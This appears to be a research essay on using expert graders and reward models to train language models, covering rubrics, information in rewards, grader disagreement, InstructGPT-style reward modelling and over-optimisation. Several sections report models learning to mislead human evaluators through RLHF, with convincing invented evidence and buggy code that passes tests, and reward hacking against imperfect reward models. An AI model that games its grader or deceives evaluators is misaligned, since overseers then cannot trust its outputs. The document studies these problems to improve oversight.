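Comparisons may not always be more efficient for LLM judges. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026), a judge scoring answers separately on two traits needed about seven calls per answer to match the reliability of 1.6 calls with comparisons, but scores for overall quality were more reliable to begin with.

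Yang and colleagues did not train a model on either kind of judgement. Their experiment therefore supports using choices to recognise better drafts, but it does not show how training on them would affect a policy's writing.

### What points on criteria are good for

*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of detail in judgements. A holistic judgement gives one verdict on the whole output. An analytic judgement scores separate dimensions, such as accuracy and clarity. An atomic judgement breaks quality down into yes-or-no questions, such as whether the memo states the filing deadline. A designer can turn the answers into a reward by dividing their weighted total by the maximum possible total.

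Although rubrics performed poorly, Yang and colleagues argue for keeping them as a diagnostic tool. A rubric shows which criteria a draft met and lets other people check each mark, whereas a lawyer's choice between drafts leaves no record of the reasons for it. This matters when a client or regulator wants to know what a system's score is based on. They also suggest combining the methods, for instance by having experts consult the criteria before choosing.

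A designer could base the training reward on choices between rollouts and have experts fill in rubrics for a small sample. If the policy wins more comparisons while its marks for accurate citations fall, the designer will see the problem in the rubrics.

### How much information a reward carries

GRPO receives one number for each rollout, however carefully an expert reads it. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Toby Ord calculates how little information that number can contain. He measures information in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with two equally likely answers.

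A model learning to predict text gets information from every token. Specifying one token from a vocabulary of about 100,000 takes roughly 16 bits, but a model that has already learned a lot can predict much of the text, so Ord puts the new information at around 3 bits per token for most of training. In reinforcement learning with pass-or-fail rewards, the model writes a whole rollout and receives at most one bit. That is at most 0.0001 bits per token for a rollout of 10,000 tokens, and 0.000001 for an agent's rollout of a million tokens.

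A pass/fail grade carries at most one bit of information, and only when the policy passes half the time. If the policy passes one time in 16, the average grade carries about 0.34 bits, because failure was already the likely result.

At this rate, the 100,000 expert grades that cost $985,000 would hold at most 12.5 kilobytes of information if they were all passes or fails. Other forms of judgement can hold more. A choice among n equally likely options carries log₂ n bits, which gives these upper limits:

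| Form of judgement | Most the expert can record | Most that reaches the policy as one reward |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Score from 1 to 5 | 2.3 bits | 2.3 bits |
| Choice between two rollouts | 1 bit for the pair | 1 bit for the pair |
| Twenty yes-or-no criteria | 20 bits | 4.4 bits, if the designer adds them up with equal weights |
| Critique of 50 words | about 200 bits, at 3 bits per token | depends on how the designer converts it |

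Mistakes reduce these figures. A choice that is right 66.9 per cent of the time gives only about 0.08 bits of information about which draft is better. Even without mistakes, ranking a large group through choices is slow. Sixteen rollouts have so many possible orders that a full ranking contains about 44 bits. Each choice supplies at most one bit, so an expert needs to make at least 45 choices. That would take 86 minutes at the lawyers' median pace, longer than scoring the whole group with rubrics.

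Ord himself warns against reading too much into such limits, because a model may not learn everything a signal contains and some bits are more useful than others. For example, knowing whether an attempt succeeded is nearly always useful, but much internet text is hardly worth learning. He accepts that partial credit could carry more than one bit, but doubts that a model could learn more than a few useful bits from it.

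A critique can carry more useful information than a score. For example, "The indemnity lapses if the client is sold" identifies a fault and suggests how to fix it, whereas a policy given only a score of 2 out of 5 has to find the fault by trying many variations. Much of a critique's 200 bits encodes the phrasing, but even a few words about where the fault lies can direct the policy to the right paragraph.

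### Turning comments into training

People can mark errors where they occur, so that each part of the output gets its own reward. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, tried this with a small model that answered factual questions from supplied passages. Crowd workers marked irrelevant phrases, false or unverifiable statements and missing information, and the researchers trained a separate reward model for each type of error. During reinforcement learning, an irrelevant phrase could lower the reward at the point where it occurred, while an accurate sentence elsewhere still earned credit.

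The same workers also compared four answers to each question in pairs. This took about six minutes per question, as did giving detailed feedback, so the detailed feedback cost no more. Detailed feedback was also easier for a model to learn. The reward models for the three types of error were right 70 to 78 per cent of the time on their own tasks, while the one trained on overall choices predicted the workers' choices only 57.2 per cent of the time.

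The effect on the finished model was more modest. Workers preferred the model trained on marked errors in 61 of 200 test cases and the model trained on choices in 49, with the rest tied. That difference could easily arise by chance. The evidence that the model trained on marked errors gave more complete answers is stronger, with 39 wins against 19. The answers were only about 100 words long, and marking every error in a contract would take an expert much more time.

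Free-form comments don't come with a number, so they have to be used differently. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023) used them to produce better training examples. Annotators described the most important fault in a model's summary of a Reddit post. A language model then wrote five revised summaries, and the researchers trained on the one that best addressed the comment. The method depends on a model that can follow criticism. In a simple test of removing specified words from a sentence, a GPT-3 model with 175 billion parameters made exactly the right change 38.5 per cent of the time, and one with 6.7 billion did so only 8.2 per cent of the time.

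Using comments and choices together worked better than using either alone. The researchers trained one model on the revised summaries, generated 64 summaries of each post with it, and picked the best using a reward model trained on choices. Evaluators preferred these summaries to ones written by people 50.8 per cent of the time. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022), an earlier version of the study, reached 51.0 per cent with only 100 comments, but the researchers wrote those comments themselves, and the human summaries came from Reddit. Evaluators preferred the human summaries used in the 2023 study to the Reddit ones 72 per cent of the time.

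Later researchers brought comments into reinforcement learning itself. *More Than a Score* (2026) describes recent methods that combine written critiques with numerical rewards and use successful revisions to guide the policy. In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the policy revise its answer after a critique, then trained it to write the improved answer on the first attempt. This raised accuracy on a set of logic puzzles to 80 per cent, against 37 per cent for ordinary GRPO, but accuracy on a standard set of maths problems rose only from 53 to 55 per cent. The method did less well when the researchers replaced the critique with a bare statement of whether the answer was correct. The critiques came from a much larger language model, so the experiment does not show whether an expert's comments would be worth the extra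 time they take to write.

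## How far an expert's grade can be trusted

Ye and Benton use an expert's grades as the upper limit when comparing methods. This is sensible, but it assumes the expert is right. Experts misjudge rollouts when they are tired or rushed, when a long and confident answer impresses them, or when the subject lies outside their speciality. They also disagree with one another, even after careful reading.

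### How often experts agree

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of how well models do professional tasks, measured agreement across an unusually wide range of work. It has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, set by professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. For 220 of the tasks, people from the same occupation compared a model's work with a professional's without being told which was which. Each comparison took over an hour on average.

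The researchers recorded a verdict H as 1 if the grader preferred the model's work, 0 if the grader preferred the professional's, and 0.5 for a tie. For two graders of the same work,

agreement = 1 − |H₁ − H₂|

On average, experts agreed with each other 70.8 per cent of the time by this measure, and 65.7 per cent of the time with an automated grader based on GPT-5. Two graders who each decided by coin toss would agree 50 per cent of the time.

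Suppose there are no ties, one piece of work really is better, and each expert independently has the same chance p of picking it. Two experts will then agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which equals 0.708 when p is about 0.82, so a single expert would get about 18 per cent of comparisons wrong. Some of the disagreement must be a matter of taste, though, because the graders also weighed style and layout.

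Agreement was highest for the weakest models, whose work was easiest to tell from a professional's, so experts would probably grade a policy less consistently as it improved. The rollouts in a group also come from the same policy, so they may be harder to tell apart than a model's work and a person's.

Raw percentages can mislead when one verdict is much more common than the other. For *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), physicians marked answers from five language models as correct or incorrect, and agreed 84.1 per cent of the time on average. But one of the models was right only 13.6 per cent of the time. Two physicians who marked answers correct at random, at that rate, would still agree on about 76 per cent of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

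κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

It is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The physicians' average was 0.612.

Psychiatrists did far worse in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026). Three of them rated 360 model-written replies about mental health on eight factors, using the same rubric and instructions. The researchers measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, which is near 0 when ratings depend more on the rater than on the reply and 1 when all raters agree. It ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, below the 0.40 that researchers often treat as the minimum. Interviews suggested that the psychiatrists rated the same reply differently because each had a different, coherent clinical philosophy, not because they were careless.

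Clinicians can agree much better on a narrower question. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), reliability was about 0.77 when they rated how safely chatbots handled suicide risk. Both groups had a rubric, so a rubric alone doesn't guarantee agreement. Practicing together may not be enough either. In *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* (2026), experts rating conversations that tested project management and conflict resolution reached kappas of only 0.45 to 0.64 after several rounds of calibration.

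Giving each group of rollouts to one expert removes differences in strictness, but not differences like those between the psychiatrists, who would rank the same rollouts differently. The policy would learn one clinical approach from some tasks and a conflicting one from others. A developer would have to choose an approach, or decide to accept several, before collecting grades.

### When the same expert changes

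An expert may also disagree with her own earlier judgement. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two annotators marked which uses of a rhetorical device in research papers they found annoying. The researchers hid 80 repeated items among the rest. One annotator labelled 61 of them the same way both times, and the other labelled 67 the same way.

Fatigue can show up as longer runs of the same label. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), three annotators' runs grew from about 1.4 to 1.5 identical labels at the start to 1.7 to 1.9 in later batches. The trend was clear for two of the three, and their longest runs came in the batches where agreement fell most steeply. Simple attention checks may not catch a decline in quality. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) describes an image labeller who passed such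 checks and was nearly perfect for most of a session, but got worse in the second half.

These were quick labels, so they don't show how much a lawyer or doctor drifts over a day of grading. But GRPO's division by the standard deviation can magnify a slight drift. Suppose 16 plans are equally good and the expert marks each one 0.01 lower than the one before. The first plan then gets an advantage of 1.63 and the last gets −1.63. If the software presents rollouts in the order they finished, short ones will tend to come first and score higher, so the policy will learn to write less.

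Shuffling the rollouts turns this bias into random noise. Hidden repeats show how large the noise is. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also recommends calibration tasks and periodic audits.

### Wrong answers that people approve

The lawyers in JudgmentBench favoured longer drafts, and people can also prefer a fluent wrong answer to a hesitant right one. Training on such preferences might therefore teach a policy to sound right even when it is wrong. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this on two tasks.

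In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a story of around 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Thirty-five freelancers with experience of close reading had three minutes to judge the answer, although the full story would take about 15 minutes to read at 250 words a minute. In the other task, a model wrote a program, and ten students with experience of Python had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could run the program and write their own tests.

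The researchers trained the models on automated rewards meant to imitate human judgement. They then measured how often people approved a model's outputs on questions it got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and training reward | Wrong outputs approved before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Story questions, reward model made for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions, reward model based on general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
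| Programs, passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

People's overall approval rate rose by 6.0, 9.4 and 14.3 percentage points respectively, but the models were hardly more accurate. After training, the arguments were more consistent and their invented evidence more convincing. The faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the students wrote. The students didn't put in less effort, since they spent an average of 558 seconds on each program after training and 540 before.

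Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later cast doubt on the cause in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, where they argue that serious bugs made the training unrealistic. In their full account on ICLR Blogposts, they report that the reward models were never given the story. The policy was given only the opening, which was too short to settle the answer in about 86 to 88 per cent of cases, so it could hardly learn to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound correct.

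They reran the version with general preferences, using the full story, a newer model and reasoning before each answer. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent, and they saw no reward hacking. When they cut the story again but kept the newer model, the model learned little. Reward hacking still did not return, so the missing text may not fully explain why it happened before. They didn't rerun the other two versions or repeat the tests with people. Wen and colleagues told them that the limited information was deliberate, because people with little time can't check a long source either.

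The human results still show that people approved more wrong answers from these models, but they are weak evidence that ordinary RLHF would have the same effect. The experiment is most relevant where the policy struggles to improve at the task and the grader can't check the answer. Chandna and colleagues accept the general risk, and note that production systems trained on user feedback have learned to mislead. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) also found that RLHF increased misleading language, such as weasel words and unverified claims, while the share of responses with a perfect rating rose above 80 per cent.

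None of these experiments trained a policy directly on experts' grades, but direct grading doesn't remove the incentive to convince the grader. Suppose a quarter of rollouts are right and the grader approves 90 per cent of those. If she also approves 29.6 per cent of the wrong ones, half of the rollouts she approves are wrong. If she approves 47.9 per cent of the wrong ones, that share rises to about 61 per cent. GRPO gives every approved rollout in a group the same advantage, so it reinforces the wrong ones as strongly as the right ones. Direct grades measure what a particular expert accepts in the time available, and a designer who treats them as ground truth will count the accepted mistakes as progress.

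### Long transcripts and unfamiliar subjects

Errors are harder to find in a long transcript, but people can often agree on whether an agent succeeded. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), graduate students with rubrics, action logs and screenshots agreed on the outcome of 89 to 99 per cent of the runs they checked twice.

Graders find it much harder to agree on where a run went wrong. For *LongRCA Bench* (2026), 22 computer science students looked for the step that had caused each failure. Two students chose the same step only 40.3 per cent of the time, and in 38.1 per cent of cases their choices were more than 20 steps apart. In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), agreement was moderate on which steps were errors and lower on whether the agent had later repaired them. A designer who wants to reward each step should therefore expect noisier grades than one who asks only about the result. But a grader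 who looks only at the result can miss that the agent reached it by luck or by breaking a rule.

Expertise can also be too general for the task. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024), OpenAI's contractors reviewed code written by ChatGPT. They had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each review, but some clearly didn't know the software library the code used. GDPval partly avoided this problem by matching graders to occupations, but an occupation can still be too broad, since a tax lawyer may know little about what belongs in a patent licence.

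### Working conditions

Many graders are contractors with little control over their time. The Turkish news site Bianet interviewed a communications specialist, identified as Victoria, who graded for a leading AI lab through a talent platform. Soon after she started, the client sharply cut the time allowed for each task, and contractors weren't paid for tasks that ran over. The number of workers tripled, and her work fell from 20 hours a week to a total of three hours over her last two weeks. The rubrics kept changing, and team leaders rarely answered questions about them.

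This is one anonymous account and includes no measure of accuracy, but the incentive is clear. A grader who suspects an error when time is nearly up can approve the work and get paid, or investigate and risk working unpaid. The policy is therefore most likely to go unpenalized for the errors that take longest to find.

Mercor pays about $4 million a day to 30,000 contractors, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). That averages about $133 each, or a little over an hour's work at the average rates given earlier, so short and irregular hours may be common. Other disputes concern pay. Bianet reports that Scale AI agreed in April 2026 to pay $12.5 million to settle claims that included unpaid waiting time, and Surge AI faces claims of wage theft.

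Tight limits also give contractors a reason to let a language model do the grading, as Mint reports some at Mercor did. This is hard to detect from the grades, because two contractors who consult the same model will tend to agree. A developer could mistake the higher agreement for better grading.

### More graders and more time

Having several experts grade the same rollout reduces random mistakes. If each expert picks the better work 82 per cent of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority of three will be right about 91 per cent of the time.

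If there are only two possible verdicts, a third expert needs to grade only the answers on which the first two disagree, because a third grade can't change the majority once two experts agree. At the German physicians' rate of agreement, 100 answers would need about 216 gradings instead of 300. An additional physician in that study settled 2,537 of 2,770 unresolved answers, or 91.6 per cent.

Scores need a different calculation. If one expert's reliability is r, the average of k experts' scores has a reliability of

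k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

When a single expert's grades have a reliability (r) of 0.77, the Spearman-Brown formula gives 0.87 for the average of two experts. When r is 0.30, the best figure for the psychiatrists, it takes ten experts to reach 0.80, and when r is 0.09 it takes 41. The formula assumes that experts' errors are random. If psychiatrists disagree because they have different philosophies, averaging their grades would produce a stable compromise that perhaps none of them would endorse.

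A developer could instead discard the rollouts on which experts disagree. TRAJDEBUG counted a step as an error only if all three annotators had marked it. This avoids false alarms but misses subtle errors that only one careful annotator notices. In training, it would be safer to ask that annotator what she saw.

The evidence for longer time budgets is less direct. Wen and colleagues used people without time limits to establish the right answers to the story questions, but they did not test how much an extra ten minutes would have helped their graders. Graders clearly need more time when a source takes 15 minutes to read. But extra time doesn't give them knowledge they lack, and it doesn't remove disagreement. GDPval's experts spent over an hour on each comparison and still sometimes disagreed.

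### Help from a language model

A language model can point out possible faults for the expert to check. McAleese and colleagues trained CriticGPT to do this. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and described them, then ranked several critiques of the altered code. The researchers trained a reward model on the rankings and used it to train CriticGPT.

CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than contractors did on their own. On naturally occurring errors, people preferred its critiques to contractors' critiques 63 per cent of the time. But it invented bugs and raised trivial complaints more often than people did. Contractors who started from its critique wrote more thorough reviews than unassisted contractors. Their reviews included fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT's own, but more than those of unassisted contractors. Contractors who had its help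 often deleted its comments but less often added their own, so they may have missed some of the bugs it missed.

The researchers also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a first grader had rated "flawless". When it found a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer using the critique, and in 24 per cent of these cases the problem substantially lowered the rating. Without critiques, second graders gave similarly poor ratings to only 6 per cent of "flawless" answers. The comparison exaggerates the benefit of critiques, because the 24 per cent covers only answers CriticGPT had already flagged.

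It is less certain that critiques help people reach the right verdict. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Leike, 2024) describes a test in which people judged whether programs were correct without running them. They did better on average with the critic, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. McAleese and colleagues didn't train a policy on the assisted grades, and they warned that a critic could introduce consistent biases. Extra graders would not remove such a bias if they all used the same critic.

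Newer studies show that people tend to follow the model whether or not it is right. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) gave crowd workers suggested labels for subjective tasks. The 410 participants worked no faster, but they felt more confident and their labels moved strongly towards the suggestions. When the researchers used these labels to evaluate language models, the models scored higher.

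In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people saw a model's two most likely answers to hard questions. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points where the model was right but did not improve significantly where it was wrong, which is where an expert's independent judgement is most useful.

A model's help can still be worthwhile when it is much better than the unaided reviewer. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant for checking cases in which a court may rule because the defendant hasn't responded. Reviewers caught most of its errors, and the gains from its correct advice outweighed the losses from the errors they accepted. But that isn't typical. *READY or Not* (2026) cites an analysis of 106 studies in which people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone.

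The form of a model's help matters too. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people checking facts relied too much on the model when they saw its full answer and verdict. Showing them two opposing answers or only search results reduced this, but neither helped much when the model was right. For long transcripts, the model may have to do some of the searching for errors. The failed runs in *SearchAuditor* (2026) averaged 65,100 tokens, so Claude Opus 4.6 proposed where the errors might be before a person read each run.

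High agreement between experts is harder to interpret when they have all seen the same comments from a model. In *Failure as a Process* (2026), two people reviewed each failed run of a coding agent and reached kappas of 0.78 to 0.94, but both started from the same draft by Claude. A designer could have some experts grade before they see the model's comments, which would show how much the comments change their minds.

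A more direct test is to plant known faults in a few rollouts, mix them in with the rest and count how many of the faulty ones the experts approve, with and without a critic. The faults need to resemble the policy's own mistakes. The bugs inserted to test CriticGPT were more severe and harder to find than natural ones, so a miss rate measured on them would not apply directly to ordinary work.

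## Training a reward model on expert labels collected in advance

Second opinions and planted faults make expert grades more reliable, but they also make each grade more expensive, which is easier to afford if training needs fewer grades. Developers usually reduce the number needed by collecting expert judgements before training and fitting a reward model that predicts them. OpenAI's InstructGPT is still a good example because *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives the numbers for every step.

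### From prompts to a reward model

The first step is to choose prompts. InstructGPT's reward model was trained on 33,207 prompts, of which customers had typed 26,584 into OpenAI's test interface and hired labellers had written the rest. An existing model then answers each prompt several times. For InstructGPT, this was mostly a version of GPT-3 trained to imitate answers written by people.

Next, about 40 contractors hired by OpenAI ranked the answers, four to nine for each prompt. The contractors had passed a screening test but weren't specialists in law or medicine. A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so four answers give 6 comparisons and nine give 36.

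The last step before reinforcement learning is to fit the reward model, which takes a prompt x and an answer y and returns a score r(x, y). For a pair in which people preferred y_w to y_l, the loss is

loss = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). This is the Bradley-Terry formula again, with the reward model supplying the scores. Training adjusts the model to lower the average loss over all pairs. If the preferred answer scores 1.10 higher, the model is predicting that people will choose it 75 per cent of the time, and the loss is 0.29. If it scores 1.10 lower, the loss is 1.39 and the correction is three times as strong. A labeller's mistake on an easy pair can therefore do more damage than a mistake on a close one.

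Comparisons from one ranking share answers, so 36 of them give much less information than 36 separate judgements. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass over the data because each answer appeared in several pairs. They solved this by processing all the pairs from each prompt together.

In a separate experiment, Ouyang and colleagues split the labellers into five groups and trained five reward models, leaving out a different group each time. The models predicted the choices of labellers they had trained on 72.4 per cent of the time, and the choices of labellers in the left-out group 69.6 per cent of the time. The labellers agreed with one another 72.6 per cent of the time, so the models had little room to improve.

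### Training the policy against it

The policy starts as a copy of a model that can already follow instructions. It writes an answer, and its reward is

reward = r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))

Here π is the probability that the current policy gives the answer, and π₀ is the probability that the starting model gives it. The second term penalizes the policy for moving away from the starting model. Ouyang and colleagues set β to 0.02, so if training has made an answer 1,000 times more probable, the logarithm is 6.9 and the penalty is 0.14. The average of that logarithm over the policy's own answers is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the standard measure of how far a policy has moved.

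In 85 per cent of comparisons, labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to those of GPT-3, which was the same size. They also preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with less than a hundredth as many parameters as GPT-3 to GPT-3's answers.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a variant from 2023, has no separate reward model. It trains the policy on the labelled pairs themselves, with the loss

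loss = −log σ(β [log(π(y_w|x) / π₀(y_w|x)) − log(π(y_l|x) / π₀(y_l|x))])

Training lowers this loss by making the preferred answer more probable and the rejected one less probable, relative to the starting model. DPO is simpler to run, but with a fixed set of pairs, the policy gets no feedback on any new answers it would generate.

### How far a label stretches

InstructGPT's reinforcement learning used 256,000 rollouts on about 31,000 prompts that needed no labels. To train the reward model, labellers had already read four to nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, or between 133,000 and 299,000 answers in total. That is roughly as many as the reward model graded in one run, so it saved less labelling than the ratio of nearly eight rollouts per labelled prompt suggests.

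The main saving came from reusing the reward model, which scored about 1.5 million rollouts in training policies of three sizes by two methods. Another run would have needed no new expert labels, whereas an expert's direct grade of a rollout is usually used for only one update.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) gives more recent costs. Fewer than 20 trained annotators worked over about nine months, taking between 10 seconds and 5 minutes per pair, at an estimated cost of $0.10 to $0.70 per pair. Humans fully verified fewer than 500,000 pairs, so at those prices the verification cost less than $350,000. The verified pairs made up a couple of per cent of the final training data, and an automatic process selected tens of millions more.

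These annotators were not domain experts, who cost far more. At $125 an hour and the median pace of the lawyers in JudgmentBench, choosing between two drafts costs $4. Ten thousand choices would take 320 hours and cost $40,000, about 4% of the price of grading 100,000 rollouts directly.

### Why the reward model fails as the policy moves

A reward model learns from expert labels on a sample of an earlier model's output. In that sample, longer legal memos may nearly always be better, so the reward model learns to give longer memos higher scores. The policy then writes memos longer than any the experts saw, including some in which the extra pages add nothing. The reward model still scores these highly because the experts never labeled any memos like them.

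Random errors also matter, even when the outputs stay similar. Suppose each score is the true quality plus an independent, normally distributed error. Selecting high scores then selects partly for lucky errors, and the share of the apparent gain that is real is

Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

If the error variance is half the quality variance, two-thirds of the gain is real. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, point out that errors of this kind can shrink a gain but not turn it into a loss. They attribute the eventual fall in quality mainly to the policy producing outputs outside the range the labels covered.

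One of their examples is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" They sampled many answers from a model and kept the one that a small reward model scored highest, a method known as best-of-n. With 10 samples, the top answer was a sponge. With 100, it was a tornado. The small reward model scored the tornado much higher than the sponge, but a larger reward model scored it much lower. With 30,000, the top answer was a pothole, which both models scored highly. Results on single questions are erratic, and the pattern becomes clear only in averages over many questions.

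### The over-optimisation curves

Measuring those averages with people would have been very expensive, so Gao and colleagues instead used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They used these labels to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and then optimised policies against the smaller models. The scores that the smaller models gave the policies kept rising, while the gold model's scores rose and then fell.

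Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The average gold score R, measured from a starting value of zero, followed these curves:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constant α sets the early gain, and β, which is unrelated to the penalty coefficient above, sets how quickly the gain disappears. For reinforcement learning, the slope of the gold score is α − β log d − β. The score peaks where this slope is zero, at d = e^(α/β − 1), and its value there is βd.

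The table uses α = 1 and two values of β, chosen to show the shape of the curve and not taken from the experiment.

| KL divergence | Gold score, β = 0.4 | Gold score, β = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.45 | 1.58 |
| 20 | 1.79 (peak) | 2.46 |
| 64 | 1.35 | 3.01 |
| 106 | 0.69 | 3.09 (peak) |
| 148 | 0.00 | 3.05 |

With β = 0.4, the benefit of training peaks at a KL divergence of 20 and is gone by 148. Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models had a lower β and almost the same α, so a better reward model has roughly the effect of moving from the middle column to the right-hand one. The peak is higher, and the policy can move about five times as far before reaching it.

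The amount of labelled data mattered too. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training on 8,000 different comparisons improved them, but training four times on the same 2,000 didn't. JudgmentBench has 1,530 choices, which would have been too few in this experiment, though today's reward models start from much stronger language models and may need fewer.

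The KL penalty acted like early stopping. At a given distance from the starting policy, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty, although the researchers warn that this may depend on their training settings. If the result holds generally, the penalty can keep a policy from moving past the point where the gold score peaks, but can't raise the peak score.

DPO is also prone to over-optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement learning curve to DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold score, and found a good fit. Correcting for length didn't prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

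The gold judge limits how far these results apply to experts. Its labels always favored the answer it scored higher, whereas experts contradict one another and themselves. It was also the same kind of model as those learning from it, so they may have shared errors that the gold score could not reveal. Most importantly, the experiment treats the gold judge as correct by definition. Real experts sometimes approve answers that only look right, and a policy can exploit those mistakes as well as the reward model's, so true quality could peak before the expert's score does.

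### How many labels to buy

Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of more labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their theoretical model, no policy can gain more than

σ √(2 min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where K is the KL divergence the developer allows, M is the number of comparisons, p is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt, and σ here is the standard deviation of true quality. A small K wastes some of what the labels could teach, while a K well above log(pM) invites over-optimisation. The distance a policy can safely move therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of labels.

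Extra labels therefore become poor value after a certain point. Collecting 100,000 choices from lawyers instead of 10,000 raises the cost from $40,000 to $400,000, but raises the theoretical ceiling by only 11 per cent if p is 1, or 20 per cent if p is 0.01.

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold judge and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The square root of log M fitted the best gains closely, but log M alone fitted nearly as well, so the diminishing returns are better established than the exact curve. The trend held when they made 33.6 per cent of the labels wrong, which is about how often a single lawyer in JudgmentBench disagreed with the intended order.

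Their experiment doesn't show whether it is better to buy more comparisons per prompt or more prompts, because every prompt had 300 comparisons. The smallest set covered only two prompts, and every larger set added new ones. They also used no human labels, and they selected or reweighted existing answers instead of training a policy.

### Reward models that write their verdicts

Many newer reward models give their verdict as text, sometimes after reasoning about both answers. These generative reward models can be more accurate on held-out labels, but *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) found that choosing one for that reason can be a mistake.

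Researchers trained a 32-billion-parameter gold judge on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories, using readers' votes as labels. They then trained smaller judges on the gold judge's choices, some that answered immediately and others that reasoned first. The judges that reasoned were more accurate at every size, but when each judge was used to train a policy to write stories, the ones that answered immediately produced the better policy in seven of eight matched comparisons. The average gap at the peak was 126 Elo points, equivalent to winning about two-thirds of the time.

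Likewise, a 79.2 per cent accurate version of one judge trained a better policy than a later version that was 82.3 per cent accurate.

These results do not show that reasoning makes a judge worse, because the two kinds of judge were also trained differently. The gold judge also answered immediately, so it may have shared preferences with the judges that came out ahead. When a different model compared 80 pairs of stories, the policies trained by the immediate judges won only 42. The winning policies also had faults. In one setting, 94 per cent of the stories from the best checkpoint began with the same line.

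Using a larger judge helped even when the judge was already bigger than the policy, particularly for judges that answered immediately. A developer choosing between reward models could train a small policy against each and have experts compare the results. At $4 per comparison, 200 comparisons would cost $800, which is little compared with the cost of training a large policy against the wrong reward model.

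### Dividing the budget between experts, other people and models

Few projects need an expert for every label, but it is hard to know which labels need one. A trained annotator can tell which of two summaries is clearer, and a language model can label a pair for much less than an annotator or an expert charges.

Miranda and colleagues (2025) proposed hybrid preference routing. As *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) describes it, the method predicts how well a reward model would perform after training on different mixtures of human and AI labels, then uses the best predicted mixture to decide whether a person or a model labels each comparison. Miranda and colleagues tested the method with reward models and best-of-n selection, which left open whether the benefit carries over to a policy trained by reinforcement learning or DPO.

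*Who Should We Listen to More?* also uses human labels for a limited number of selected comparisons and has a model label the rest, but it aims to represent people with different preferences. It then trains a policy with DPO on both kinds of label. This would suit a field like psychiatry, where experts disagree for principled reasons and a mixture of labels chosen only for average accuracy might ignore one school of thought.

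Cheap labels from an AI judge are useful only if their errors are tolerable, and buying more of them doesn't remove a consistent bias. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) defines that bias as any difference between the probability that people prefer an answer and the probability that the AI judge prefers it. A developer can estimate the bias by having experts label some of the same pairs of answers as the AI judge.

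Suppose a model labels 50,000 pairs of legal drafts and picks the longer draft 70 per cent of the time. Lawyers label a random 1,000 of those pairs and pick the longer draft 55 per cent of the time, while the model picks it 70 per cent of the time on the same pairs. The model's bias towards length, relative to the lawyers, is then about 15 percentage points. If the lawyers and the model disagree on 30 per cent of pairs, the standard error of that estimate is about 1.7 points. The lawyers' labels cost $4,000 and make it possible to measure this bias, which another million AI labels would not.

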